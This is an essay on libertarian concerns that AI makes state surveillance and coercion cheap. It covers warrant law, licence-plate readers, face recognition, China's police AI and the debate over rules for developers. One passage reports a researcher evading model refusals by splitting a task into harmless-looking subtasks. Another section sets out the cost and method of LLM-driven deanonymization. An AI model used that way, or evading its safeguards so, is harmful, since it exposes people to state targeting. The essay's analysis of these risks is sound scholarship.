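# AI-enabled state surveillance and coercion as a libertarian reason to constrain AI

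## Libertarian objections to coercion and the two kinds of AI rule

Libertarianism is a family of political views that treat individual freedom as the highest political value and coercion as its opposite. Coercion here means using force or the threat of force, including fines, prosecution and the withdrawal of legal permission, to make people act against their will. Many libertarians now argue that the main danger of artificial intelligence is that governments will use it to watch, police, censor and punish people on a scale that once required huge numbers of officials. That argument doesn't settle whether libertarians should want fewer AI rules or more. Some AI rules bind the state itself, while others bind the companies that build AI and have to be enforced by someone with the power to punish. Most of the debate has taken place in the United States, so most of its vocabulary comes from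 American law.

### The presumption against coercion

Many libertarians start from self-ownership, the idea that each person has the kind of control over their own body and labour that an owner has over a possession. If that is right, nobody may force a person to serve other people's good, or even that person's own good. Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) made academic philosophers take the view seriously, concluded that taxing earnings to redistribute them is morally on a par with forced labour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism*, many forms of economic regulation face the same objection, because libertarians take freedom of contract as seriously as the freedom to choose one's friends or religion.

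The International Encyclopedia of Political Science (2011) describes an extremely strong moral presumption against using physical force on people who have not consented, except to prevent or punish violations of self-ownership. People may therefore restrain someone who is about to violate their rights, so a neighbour who sees a man lighting a fuse need not wait for the explosion. Libertarians disagree about how likely, or how near, the harm must be. On the strictest reading of self-ownership, a factory could not let one harmless particle of smoke drift onto a person who had not agreed to it, and most human activity would have to stop. Eric Mack, a libertarian philosopher, answers that a good theory leaves people some "elbow room". An AI model that might help someone kill thousands of people, with a probability nobody can state with confidence, falls somewhere between the lit fuse and the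 harmless smoke.

Libertarians also disagree widely about how much government to accept. Lysander Spooner, a nineteenth-century American anarchist, argued that a state's laws are either superfluous, because they repeat natural justice, or illegitimate, because they contradict it. Nozick defended a minimal state that only protects people's rights. He imagined a territory in which people pay private associations to protect them. One association comes to dominate, because members gain when more of their neighbours join. It then outlaws rivals, on the ground that their procedures for settling disputes are risky, and owes the people it has overruled protection at least as good as they had before. So even in Nozick's argument, a risk to others can justify a prohibition. Anarchists reject this justification. They also doubt that a monopoly protector would stay within its limits, and the Stanford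 Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nozick never tried to show that it would.

Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-born economist, is closer to the centre. Writers usually class him as a classical liberal, because he argued mainly from economics and the nature of law and less from natural rights. Libertarians disagree about what coercion means. In a chapter republished by Mises Daily as *F.A. Hayek and the Concept of Coercion*, the economist Murray Rothbard praised Hayek for defining freedom as the absence of coercion but attacked his definition of coercion. Rothbard wanted to limit the term to physical violence and the threat of it. This disagreement matters less for state action, because most kinds of libertarians regard a law as a threat of force. If a company ignores a fine, the state can eventually seize its property.

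### States, firms and the incentives of officials

Most libertarians accept what philosophers call the moral parity thesis, which holds that people who act for the state have the same rights and duties as everyone else. An act that would be theft or kidnapping in a private person therefore needs just as much justification in an official. Libertarians distinguish the state by its powers, not by the character of its officials. It can tax and jail people, and it claims the sole right to do so within its territory, whereas a customer who dislikes a company can usually leave it. An introductory essay at Econlib, an economics education site, similarly contrasts voluntary exchange with taxes, which are backed by force, and regulations, which bind people who object to them.

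That contrast does not always hold. Liberal critics of Nozick argue that a dominant protection company would hold overwhelming private power, much as feudal lords did, without a duty to govern on behalf of everybody. Left-libertarians also worry about big business, but they blame government, since they think large firms owe much of their position to state favours. Either argument is a reason to doubt that a powerful AI company is harmless just because it has no police force.

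Distrust of officials also comes from public choice theory, a branch of economics that studies politics by assuming that voters, politicians and civil servants respond to incentives much as shoppers and shopkeepers do. Its best-known founder, James Buchanan, won the Nobel prize in economics in 1986. Buchanan (2003) recalled in *Politics Without Romance* that mid-twentieth-century economists had listed many ways that markets fail and had assumed that governments would correct the failures perfectly. Public choice theorists asked what officials stood to gain from making the corrections.

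They point to a few standard mechanisms. The head of an agency gets little of the feedback that profit and loss give a business, and has strong reasons to protect the agency's budget, staff, discretion and jurisdiction. Firms spend money competing for the monopolies and tariffs a government can grant, which economists call rent seeking, and everything the losers spend is wasted. A licence that keeps out competitors may be worth a lot of money to a few firms, while each of several million customers loses too little to bother organising against it. The regulator then hears mostly from the firms it regulates and may end up serving them, which is called regulatory capture.

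Buchanan claimed only that incentives still affect people once they take public office, which does not prove that every agency goes bad. He conceded that people act from many motives, that officials may to some degree pursue the general interest, and that the economic model predicts less well in politics than in markets. The essay at Econlib applies the point against people who think politics is always wicked as well as against people who think a market failure is enough to justify a new agency.

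Buchanan also distinguished ordinary politics, the day-to-day decisions of legislatures, from constitutional politics, which sets the rules that limit those decisions. He thought majority rule was tolerable in ordinary politics only where there was broad consensus on the constitutional rules. In AI policy, a rule that limits what officials can do belongs in spirit to the constitutional level, while a rule that officials administer belongs to ordinary politics and is subject to its bargaining.

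### The Fourth Amendment and the third-party doctrine

The best-known American limit on investigators is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution. *From Writs to Wires* (Eddington, Anthony and colleagues, 2026), a feature from the libertarian Cato Institute, begins the amendment's history with the writs of assistance, which British customs officers used to search colonists' homes, shops and ships. The Massachusetts lawyer James Otis attacked the writs in a five-hour speech in court in 1761. The amendment that grew out of such grievances protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. Justice Elena Kagan restated the rule for the Supreme Court majority in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), writing that officers who search for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant from a neutral magistrate. The magistrate must find probable cause,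 meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence, and the warrant must specify what the officers may search. Emergencies can excuse officers from getting a warrant.

The third-party doctrine has left a large gap in this protection for about fifty years. Under it, people lose constitutional privacy protection for information they share with a company or anyone else. The Court built the doctrine in two cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), it held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips held by the bank, because he had handed them over voluntarily and taken the risk that the bank would pass them on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it applied the same reasoning to the numbers a telephone subscriber dials. Eddington and colleagues object that nobody can hold a bank account without sharing information with the bank, so sharing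 it is not a real choice. In a Cato survey, 83 percent of Americans said the government should need a warrant to see personal financial records, though Cato campaigns on the issue.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) was the first major limit on the doctrine's reach over digital records. Police investigating a string of robberies had ordered a phone company, without a warrant, to turn over a week of records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had used. The records placed Timothy Carpenter within an area of between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles, but they did so about 101 times a day. The Court held that obtaining them was a search, because phone records track people into homes and doctors' offices, cover everyone whether or not the police suspect them, and let police trace past movements. Before such records existed, following someone for weeks was so difficult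 and expensive that police rarely did it, and people reasonably relied on that for some of their privacy.

The Court also held that the third-party doctrine did not settle the case, because a log of someone's movements reveals far more than a deposit slip. Nor does a phone owner share the log in any ordinary sense, since it is almost impossible to live a modern life without a phone. The justices left open whether police could obtain less than seven days of location data without a warrant.

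*Chatrie*, decided on 29 June 2026, closed most of that opening. After a credit union robbery in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a warrant that required Google to produce location data for every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. Google's records were much more detailed than those in *Carpenter*, giving a position about every two minutes, accurate to about twenty metres. The search started with 19 devices and ended with three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. Six of the nine justices disagreed, and the Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

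Google's conduct complicates the contrast between the dangerous state and the firm one can leave. The company nudged people into the tracking by warning Android users that their devices would not work correctly without it. But it also restrained the police. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out that officers first asked for further data and account details on all 19 devices and cut the list only because Google insisted. In July 2025 the company moved these records onto users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer warrants of this kind.

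Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He would drop the reasonable-expectations test and the third-party doctrine and ask instead whether the government had searched something that belonged to the person. He cited a Cato brief on the many states that treat digital records as personal property. He also asked the majority why bank records are truly shared if location data that a user gives to Google is not. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the majority had gone much too far in protecting suspects' information that companies collect and own. He added that the ruling would almost certainly not help Chatrie, because police had relied on a warrant in good faith.

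The third-party doctrine therefore survives, though its limits are uncertain. The majority distinguished *Miller* and *Smith* without overruling them, and banks, shops and other companies hold much of the data a government might want an AI system to analyse.

### Limits on the state and rules for developers

A limit on state use is a legal restriction on what government bodies may do with AI or with the data that feeds it. The warrant requirement is such a limit whenever it keeps data from an agency. Legislators can also, for instance, close the data-broker loophole, which lets agencies buy personal data they would need a warrant to demand, or narrow Section 702, which authorizes surveillance of foreigners' communications but also collects Americans' messages. Such laws take power away from officials, so libertarians can support them without a special theory of AI.

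Frontier-model safety rules impose legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, with the aim of preventing very large harms. Recent American state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such rules bind private companies and give officials something to enforce, so the presumption against coercion and the public-choice worries both apply to them. They vary widely in how much they require, so it helps to rank them by how demanding they are.

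1. Public disclosure: the developer must publish its safety plans or its own assessments of a model's risks.
2. Incident reporting: the developer must tell a government body, within a fixed time, when something goes seriously wrong.
3. Outside audit: the developer must let an independent organisation check its safety work and its compliance with the law.
4. Government testing: a public body examines the model itself for dangerous abilities, either by agreement with the developer or by legal order.
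5. Pre-release approval, also called licensing: the developer needs the government's permission before it may release the model.
6. A ban or pause: the law forbids developers to build or release certain models, either permanently or until some condition is met.

By mid-2026, American lawmakers had taken up the less restrictive rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a think tank's comparison of state and federal proposals, describes disclosure duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to post a written framework for managing catastrophic risk. Both laws also require incident reports, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois legislators went further with SB 315, a bill that would require third-party audits of large developers, and the draft Great American AI Act, a bipartisan federal proposal, would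 license the auditors as well. A White House executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary government testing, in which developers share models before release so that the federal government can assess national security and cybersecurity risks. Pre-release approval is familiar from aviation, where a manufacturer needs a federal certificate for a new type of airliner before airlines can fly passengers in it.

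Every constraint on AI considered here, except voluntary testing, involves coercion in the libertarian sense. Even under the mildest, a developer that fails to publish what SB 53 requires faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

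## How AI lowers the cost of surveillance and coercion

The labour that surveillance requires has long helped protect people from their governments, alongside the law. For most of history, governments could watch only a few people closely. The Supreme Court relied on this limit in *Carpenter* when it observed that police had rarely followed anyone for weeks. The libertarian fear of government AI rests largely on the claim that this practical protection is disappearing.

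To coerce a person over something they did or said, officials have to collect information, link it to that person, work out what it means, decide whom to pursue and act. AI has cut the cost of these stages by very different amounts. It has made reading the information extremely cheap, but officials still need police officers to make arrests.

### Collecting information

A roadside camera records everyone who drives past, whereas a detective tailing a suspect learns about one person. The Atlanta company Flock Safety runs the best-known American network of automated licence-plate readers, cameras that turn each passing plate into text police can search. Rankin and Lauer (2026) report for the Associated Press that thousands of police agencies in 49 states can search and share the data. Flock says it has 120,000 plate-reading cameras, according to a CNN report excerpted in Slashdot's *Flock Cameras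 Are Being Destroyed Across the US*. The Flaw, a legal magazine, puts the network's volume at 20 billion vehicles a month.

Flock cameras cost each buyer little. Raleigh, North Carolina, spends about $75,000 a year on its cameras, according to the City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?*. The city credits them with helping to clear 244 criminal cases and find seven missing people between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, or less than $500 per case. Nobody knows how many of those cases officers would have solved anyway, and Flock supplied some of the answers on the city's page. Still, the figures explain why police departments like the cameras.

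Once one agency has collected data, others can use it for purposes the people who paid for the cameras never discussed. Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast* reports that Denver police ran more than 1,400 searches on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reports in its EFFector newsletter that someone used Flock's network to look for a person who had self-administered an abortion. Coin Center's *Flock is different* describes the result as a "quasi-national surveillance effort" that local police departments seem to have joined.

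How long data is kept matters as much as how much is collected. In August 2026 Flock announced that it would cut its standard retention period from 30 days to seven, with longer storage for evidence in a numbered case. Lartey (2026), in *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech*, describes a Missouri executive order that requires deletion within 30 days and a Wyoming bill that would require it within three minutes, both with exceptions for records that bear on an investigation. A record kept for three minutes can still help police spot a stolen car as it passes, but it can't show them where the car's owner spent the last month.

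AI contributed only modestly to this stage. A court brief by employees of OpenAI and Google, quoted in the forum post *I want the deal that the US government got*, estimates that the United States already had about 70 million surveillance cameras in 2018. Most of their footage was harmless in practice because nobody looked at it. The journalist James Ball makes the same point about London in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026), noting that the police still don't find stolen bicycles even though the city is full of cameras.

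### Linking records to a person

A photograph of a stranger or an angry post from an anonymous account is of little use to officials who can't identify the person. Officials used to identify people by asking them for identification, questioning others who might know them, or getting a court order for a company's records.

Face recognition removes much of that work. ICE and other parts of the Department of Homeland Security use a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which lets an agent photograph someone and search government databases for a match. The databases hold more than 1.2 billion face images, and agents have used them while detaining American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). The privacy group EPIC (2025) learned from department paperwork that people can't opt out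 and that the department keeps the data for 15 years, even for US citizens. According to a report summarised in Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*, border agents in Chicago used the app on minors, and the department had published no policy for it. The libertarian magazine Reason reports that no comprehensive law regulates federal use of face recognition.

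Commercial data supplies other links. Ball points out that a person who once used a social media account to log in to a delivery service has tied that account to a name and possibly a home address, and federal agencies can buy such records without a warrant. Flock's product Nova combines plate data with public records and commercially available data, according to the encyclopedia entry *Flock Safety*; the company dropped a plan to include data from security breaches after the news site 404 Media reported it. The ACLU of South Dakota argues that joining plate records to data brokers' files gives police an automated way around the legal checks on them.

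The best measurement of what AI adds here comes from *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), which tested large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI that powers chatbots. The researchers found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles under their real names. They removed the names, handles and links, had a model summarise what was left, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent identified 226 people, or 67 percent. It named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise mostly gave no answer. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator could need hours.

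Earlier techniques needed tidy data, such as lists of film ratings, that a program could match column by column. Lermen and colleagues built a pipeline that extracts clues from ordinary posts, searches for similar profiles and then has a model reason about the most likely candidates. When they required 99 percent of its matches to be correct, it linked 45.1 percent of Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile, against 0.1 percent for an older method. They stress that the models use clues a skilled investigator would also notice, so the saving is in labour.

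Suppose an agency wanted names for 10,000 anonymous accounts that had praised a protest. At the agent's rates, it would spend $10,000 to $40,000 and get about 6,700 right names and 740 wrong ones. Real results would probably be worse, because the agent was tested on people who had linked their forum accounts to LinkedIn and so weren't trying very hard to hide. Lermen and colleagues expect careful users to be harder to find, but see no reason why a well-calibrated system should make more wrong guesses about them. Even if the number of wrong guesses stayed the same, fewer right ones would mean that a larger share of the people on the agency's list had nothing to do with the accounts.

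### Reading and summarising

The security researcher Bruce Schneier distinguishes surveillance from spying in Schneier (2026), *AI and Spying*. A private detective who puts someone under surveillance reports where they went and whom they met, while one who spies on them reports what they said. Computers made mass surveillance cheap decades ago because a list of phone calls is easy to sort, but conversations were harder to analyze. "Spying is limited by the need for human labor," Schneier wrote, in a passage quoted in Malwarebytes' *In conversation*.

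The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications for the US government, ran into this limit when it collected far more data than its staff could analyse. Ball, who worked on *The Guardian*'s coverage of the documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, recalls that the agency's director wanted to "collect it all". When Congress asked what the mass collection programme had achieved, the agency could point only to one $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group.

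A rough calculation shows how much language models change this. If each of about 330 million Americans speaks or writes 10,000 words a day, the total is 3.3 trillion words, or about 4.4 trillion tokens, the word fragments that AI companies bill for. A person reading 250 words a minute reads 120,000 words in an eight-hour shift, so reading everything would take about 27 million people working every day, roughly a sixth of all Americans with jobs. Prices differ greatly between small models and the strongest ones, so the table gives the cost of reading the same text with AI at several prices.

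| Reader | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI at $0.10 per million tokens | $440,000 | about $160 million |
| AI at $1 per million tokens | $4.4 million | about $1.6 billion |
| AI at $5 per million tokens | $22 million | about $8 billion |
| People at the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour | about $1.6 billion | about $580 billion |

Even at the highest of these prices, the model costs about one-seventieth as much as the people. An agency could reduce the cost further by having a cheap model discard uninteresting material and sending only the rest to a better model.

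The calculation leaves out the hardest part, collecting the words. Americans speak most of their words aloud to other people, with no microphone running, and many of the rest travel in encrypted messages or sit on company servers that police need a warrant to search. Storing text would add little to the cost, since a day of it would fill only about 20 terabytes, but recording and transcribing speech would cost much more.

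Following up on errors would cost even more. If the model wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, officials would have 330,000 false leads a day, and spending an hour on each would keep about 41,000 people busy full time. When reading is cheap, follow-up becomes the bottleneck. To use the output, a government has to hire investigators, accept many mistakes or narrow its search to people it already cares about.

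Schneier's *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026) describes similar tools for video that let officials ask questions about footage in ordinary language, for example about a vehicle that has passed the same spot several times. A European official told reporters that his country could now "look for behaviour, not objects". American police have used Flock to search for people by description, such as a person on a skateboard. According to Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026), some searches mention a person's race or signs of their political affiliation.

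### Choosing targets

Police investigations traditionally began with a crime or a tip, and police had too few officers to pursue everything. They had to concentrate on serious offences, which gave ordinary people some protection from obscure or rarely enforced laws.

Software can now identify suspects as well as gather evidence against them. The American Civil Liberties Union reports that Flock analyses driving patterns and flags to police those that suggest organised crime, so a driver can attract attention without anyone having reported an offence. In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (2025), the law professor Matthew Tokson argues that pervasive monitoring could give police probable cause against nearly everybody in an area for minor offences such as speeding or jaywalking. Under current law, officers could then arrest and search almost anyone, and they could choose people for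 political reasons while enforcing a neutral law.

Libertarians have long complained that there are too many laws, and cheap detection makes the complaint more urgent. A legislature may pass a petty rule assuming that police will seldom enforce it. Once enforcement costs almost nothing, the same rule allows much more coercion.

The misuse that reporters have documented is mostly personal. By August 2026 *The Washington Post* had found about 50 cases of officers using plate databases for unauthorised purposes, often to follow wives, girlfriends or former partners. In San Jose, California, police officials said an officer had looked up a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence, then told the cousin where she was. The department fired him, but Lartey reports that he escaped criminal charges partly because California's law on unauthorised searches doesn't cover plate data. Headlines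 collected by the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, include one about Georgia arresting at least 20 officials for misusing the database.

These cases show that officials can run searches with few checks, but also that digital searches leave traces. Savannah's police department fired six employees in August 2026 after Flock's audit tool exposed their searches. An officer who sat outside a former girlfriend's house in the 1980s left no such log. Mike Fox of the Cato Institute argues in *The Digital Panopticon* (2026) that logs record abuse only after it has happened. Flock is now making the audit tool compulsory and will require a case code for each search. Robert Frommer, an attorney at the Institute for Justice, calls these changes "window dressing" because police would still decide whom to search for without asking a judge. Audits are also least effective against searches that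 senior officials want, since those officials employ the auditors.

### Acting on the choice

AI has lowered costs least at the final stage, enforcement. Flock can alert armed officers within seconds and direct them to the car, but they still have to stop it. Prosecutors and judges still have to handle any case that follows, and prisons have to house those convicted.

Speed also creates dangers when the data is wrong. Fox describes a Colorado driver whom police have stopped repeatedly because Flock cameras misread his plate, and a Tennessee grandmother who spent more than five months in jail after face recognition linked her to a crime in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. The Flaw reports that an officer paid $35,000 to settle a case over another Flock stop. One headline collected by the Institute for Justice gives an error rate of 71 percent in one California city, and another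 connects the figure to alerts. A camera can make errors on a small share of the plates it reads and still have a high error rate among its alerts, because very few passing cars are stolen. The low overall rate doesn't protect a driver when an officer believes a false alert.

A government needs hardly any staff to issue a fine, cancel a licence or put a name on a blacklist. *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), by Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney, describes what happened to Lao Duan, a Chinese man blacklisted for not repaying loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognised him at an intersection, and a large electronic billboard displayed his face, name and ID number with a message calling him untrustworthy. Schneier and Penney expect systems like this to fine people automatically for littering or jaywalking.

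They worry most about chilling effects, in which people censor themselves and conform because they think someone may be watching. Self-censorship is the easiest form of control for a government, because it doesn't have to punish most people. The effect is also hard to measure, and they argue that it occurs without estimating its size.

### Officials who refuse

Governments have been limited by their need for people as well as money. A state needs people to carry out its orders, and they sometimes refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (Barak, 2026) uses East Germany to show how many people surveillance took. About 1 percent of the population informed for the Stasi, the secret police, in addition to its full-time staff. The same share of today's US population would be 3.3 million people, any of whom could refuse or leak.

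Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, argues that AI could give a government a bureaucracy loyal to whoever controls the models. AI agents in that bureaucracy would not leak, blow the whistle or disobey an illegal order. For example, if AI agents did the work of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, its leaders could open tax investigations into large numbers of political enemies without any advance in robotics. Even an AI agent with good values might go along with this. A human auditor who reads the news may notice that every file belongs to a critic of the president, but an agent that sees one file at a time cannot.

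Tokson makes the same argument about force. When South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, staff and legislators blocked the doors. One soldier pointed his rifle at an opposition spokeswoman who had grabbed it. She asked whether he was ashamed, and he backed down. Tokson expects that a machine would have followed its orders. He adds that a ruler with automated police needs the loyalty of fewer commanders, so a smaller group could seize and hold power.

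Human refusal has a mixed record. East Germany recruited informers who kept informing for decades. Most officials in most repressive states obey. Refusal seems to matter mainly at moments of crisis, as in Seoul, or when one well-placed person leaks, as Snowden did.

AI models also don't always comply. In an experiment by Lermen and colleagues on interviews with scientists, the agent refused or gave no answer in 22 of 33 cases. But an earlier researcher got around such safeguards by splitting the job into small tasks that each looked harmless, which is very close to Barak's worry about the tax agent. Developers also decide what their models refuse, and they can change those limits. Anthropic and the Pentagon have been fighting over whether a developer may keep such limits when its customer is the government.

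### Evidence from China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues offer some of the best statistical evidence that AI helps a government suppress dissent. They studied China from 2013 to 2020, before chatbots, so their results concern face recognition. They combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats with nearly three million government contracts, and picked out the contracts that local police had signed with face-recognition companies.

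When unrest in a prefecture, a Chinese administrative area usually centred on a city, rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), police purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This makes it hard to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police with the most AI also face the most protest. The researchers therefore used the weather, because some conditions make discontent more likely to turn into protest and police can't control them. If face recognition suppresses unrest, weather that favours protest should lead to less unrest where police have already bought more of the technology.

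A one standard deviation larger stock of police AI reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather on protests by about a quarter, and a larger stock of both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half. Cameras alone had no such effect, which suggests that analysing the footage mattered more than recording it. Face recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no clear difference either, so the result probably isn't just due to richer or better-run places buying more AI.

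A year after police bought the technology, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new hires took desk jobs. Companies that won police contracts after unrest released about 49 percent more software over the next two years, including commercial products, so police spending on repression helped fund better AI.

The evidence has weaknesses. Although the weather was random, police did not buy AI at random, and those who bought more may have tightened control in other ways too. The main estimate is only marginally significant in the simplest analysis, but it becomes firmer when the researchers control for population. Beraja and colleagues claim only that AI supplies part of the state's coercive capacity, and they warn against concluding that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

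Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, accept that AI can make repression cheaper in the short run but doubt that it can predict dissent well. A government that scores people for risk must choose a threshold, and it will punish and anger many harmless people if the threshold is low or miss real opponents if it is high. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better engineering won't remove this trade-off because genuine threats are rare, citizens adapt by wearing masks or using coded language, and local officials manipulate the figures their superiors use to judge them.

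A surveillance system can flag far more wrong people than right ones, mainly because the people it looks for are rare. Suppose 33,000 people in a country of 330 million, or one in 10,000, are planning something the government fears. A system that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would produce about 30,000 correct names and 3.3 million wrong ones.

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that China responds with "threshold whiplash", tightening control at sensitive moments and then abruptly loosening it. Their main example is the end of the zero-covid policy. In November 2022, after nearly three years of strict lockdowns, protesters across the country held up blank sheets of paper, which were awkward to censor. The government announced a sweeping relaxation on 7 December. The episode shows that a state with a vast surveillance system could still misjudge public anger.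 It is weaker evidence about AI, because officials were enforcing health rules and a badly set algorithm was at most one of their problems.

The threshold argument also applies only to governments that need to discover their opponents. A ruler who already knows who the critics are needs a pretext to punish them, as in the selective enforcement that Tokson and Barak describe. A ruler who governs by fear may not mind a high rate of false accusations.

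Neither work studies a democracy. Beraja and colleagues show that police can use the technology to suppress protest when courts don't stop them, but they can't show how often American police would want to or whether judges would let them. The backlash that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe should be stronger in a democracy, where people whom police wrongly stop can sue, vote and lobby a city council. Flock faced a similar backlash in 2026. More than 50 agencies or local governments cancelled, suspended or rejected contracts or switched off cameras between January and mid-August, according to a campaign group's count that Rankin and Lauer cite. Republicans in Congress also introduced at least two bills to restrict the technology.

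Drivers can see Flock's roadside cameras, but voters can't see an agency buying location data or running a model over millions of messages. They can't object to surveillance they don't know about. The public learned of the NSA's mass collection because a contractor leaked it.

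## The claim that the state is the main AI danger, and who makes it

Cheap surveillance would be a reason to worry about governments even if AI posed no other danger. Many libertarians go further and say that government use of AI is a bigger danger than private misuse or AI systems themselves. People with different goals make this claim, including a war journalist, a civil liberties lawyer, a venture capitalist who worked in the White House and a think-tank scholar who opposes most federal regulation.

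### The parts of the message

The message usually has four parts: a harm, a culprit, a rival fear that the speaker thinks people take too seriously, and a remedy. Petti (2024), in *AI Warfare Is Boring but Deadly*, put the harm, the culprit and the rival fear in one line: "Bureaucrats in cubicles will kill more people than Terminator robots will." The line has no remedy, so some readers would take it as a reason to keep AI out of military targeting, and others as a reason to leave AI companies alone.

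The claim that the state is the main AI danger gets much of its force from the comparison with rogue machines. Almost anyone who worries about AI can agree that governments will misuse it, including people who want to license AI companies. But a speaker who says that governments are the danger and rogue machines are not can use that ranking to argue that lawmakers should ignore rogue machines.

The purest form of the claim is in *The Threats of AI Come from the State*, a Mises Wire essay from the Mises Institute, which promotes the Austrian school of economics. The essay criticises AI scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for warning about "bad actors" without naming the state, which it says has the worst record. Borrowing a point from Murray Rothbard, it adds that when scientists say "we" must manage AI, the word hides the difference between people who rule and people who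 obey. The essay proposes no law. It argues that much depends on whether AI becomes open, decentralised and encrypted, so that ordinary people can use it to check budgets and legislation.

The author argues for the ranking from history, comparing AI to the printing press and television, which strengthened either the rulers or the ruled depending on who used them better. That comparison only works if AI remains a tool that does what its user wants, which people who fear loss of control doubt.

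### Critics of what governments do

John Whitehead, a constitutional lawyer who founded the Rutherford Institute, a civil liberties group, warns in *The Rise of the Immortal Dictator* that AI will let police watch everyone all the time, which they now lack the staff to do. He notes that 37 federal agencies reported more than 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, twice as many as the year before. That number is weak evidence of oppression, because the agencies include the departments that run veterans' services and health programmes. His better evidence is a case in which police arrested a man over an assault on a bus driver because AI had misidentified him.

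Whitehead took his title from Elon Musk, who said in 2018 that an AI dictator would never die. Musk meant a machine ruler, but Whitehead uses the phrase for a government equipped with AI. He wants transparency, accountability and an "Electronic Bill of Rights" to protect people from AI that officials deploy without safeguards. His fear of the state hasn't made him oppose rules for developers, and he criticises President Trump for letting companies develop AI with no guardrails against risks to national security, the economy, public health or safety.

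Matthew Petti returned to the subject in Reason in September 2026, while Washington was arguing about AI agents that had broken into outside computer systems. He answered with cases in which governments were already using AI to kill:

- In a new documentary, Israeli intelligence officers describe using AI to watch and kill Palestinians in Gaza, including civilians. The Israeli military denies the allegations.
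- Russia and Ukraine have been introducing drones that choose their own targets when they lose radio contact with their pilots.
- The US military used an AI system to select more than 1,000 targets in its opening attack on Iran.

Petti concludes that AI is a tool for doing what people have long wanted to do. For governments, that means spying on and bombing their enemies "with fewer and fewer constraints".

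One of Petti's examples doesn't fit the headline's claim that governments are to blame for the people AI is "already killing". An American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed 150 people, and some journalists at first suspected that AI had picked the target. Petti reports that leaks from the investigation suggest human negligence had a major role. That supports his view that people are to blame, but it is weak evidence of how much AI adds to the danger, since careless officers could have bombed the school without AI.

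Neither Petti nor Whitehead holds public office or has an obvious financial stake in how the state treats AI companies, but both write for nonprofits that ask for donations from readers who already distrust the government.

### David Sacks and *1984*

David Sacks made the claim while he was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz released its podcast interview with him, a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), on 3 November 2025. The hosts included the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. In the transcript, StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026), Sacks says the biggest risk of AI is "not the Terminator" but "1984", the one described by George Orwell rather than by James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*.

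Sacks warned that AI might lie to people, rewriting history to suit whoever is in power. He also warned that it might spy on them, because an AI assistant that knows everything about its user is "the perfect tool for the government to monitor and control you". He called this by far the biggest risk of AI, and said that many of the regulations people were proposing out of fear would give the government this kind of control.

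Sacks argued that regulation would make AI lie. Colorado, Illinois and California had each adopted some version of a rule against algorithmic discrimination. As he described these rules, a developer is liable if its model's output feeds into a decision that hurts a protected group more than others, even if the output is true. Developers can't foresee every use of their models, so he expected them to protect themselves by adding a layer that withholds or distorts some answers. Once most people get their information through AI, he argued, that layer would shape what they believe. His example was an early version of Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of a black George Washington.

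Liability could plausibly make developers overcautious, but Google built Gemini that way without any law requiring it, so the example shows a company's choice. The argument also concerns discrimination law. A developer that has to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes, or report a serious incident, has no reason to change what its model says about George Washington. Pre-release approval is different, because officials who can block a model could also demand changes to its answers. But Sacks opposed approval mainly because he thought it would be slow and would favour companies with the best lobbyists. He said some applications for chip licences had sat for two years, while new models come out every three or four months.

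He went straight from surveillance to regulation without mentioning warrants, data brokers or limits on agencies. Yet a safety rule for developers does not give police new access to anyone's messages. His examples of Orwellian government came from the Biden administration and from states run by Democrats. In the same year, immigration agents in the administration he served were scanning people's faces with the Mobile Fortify app.

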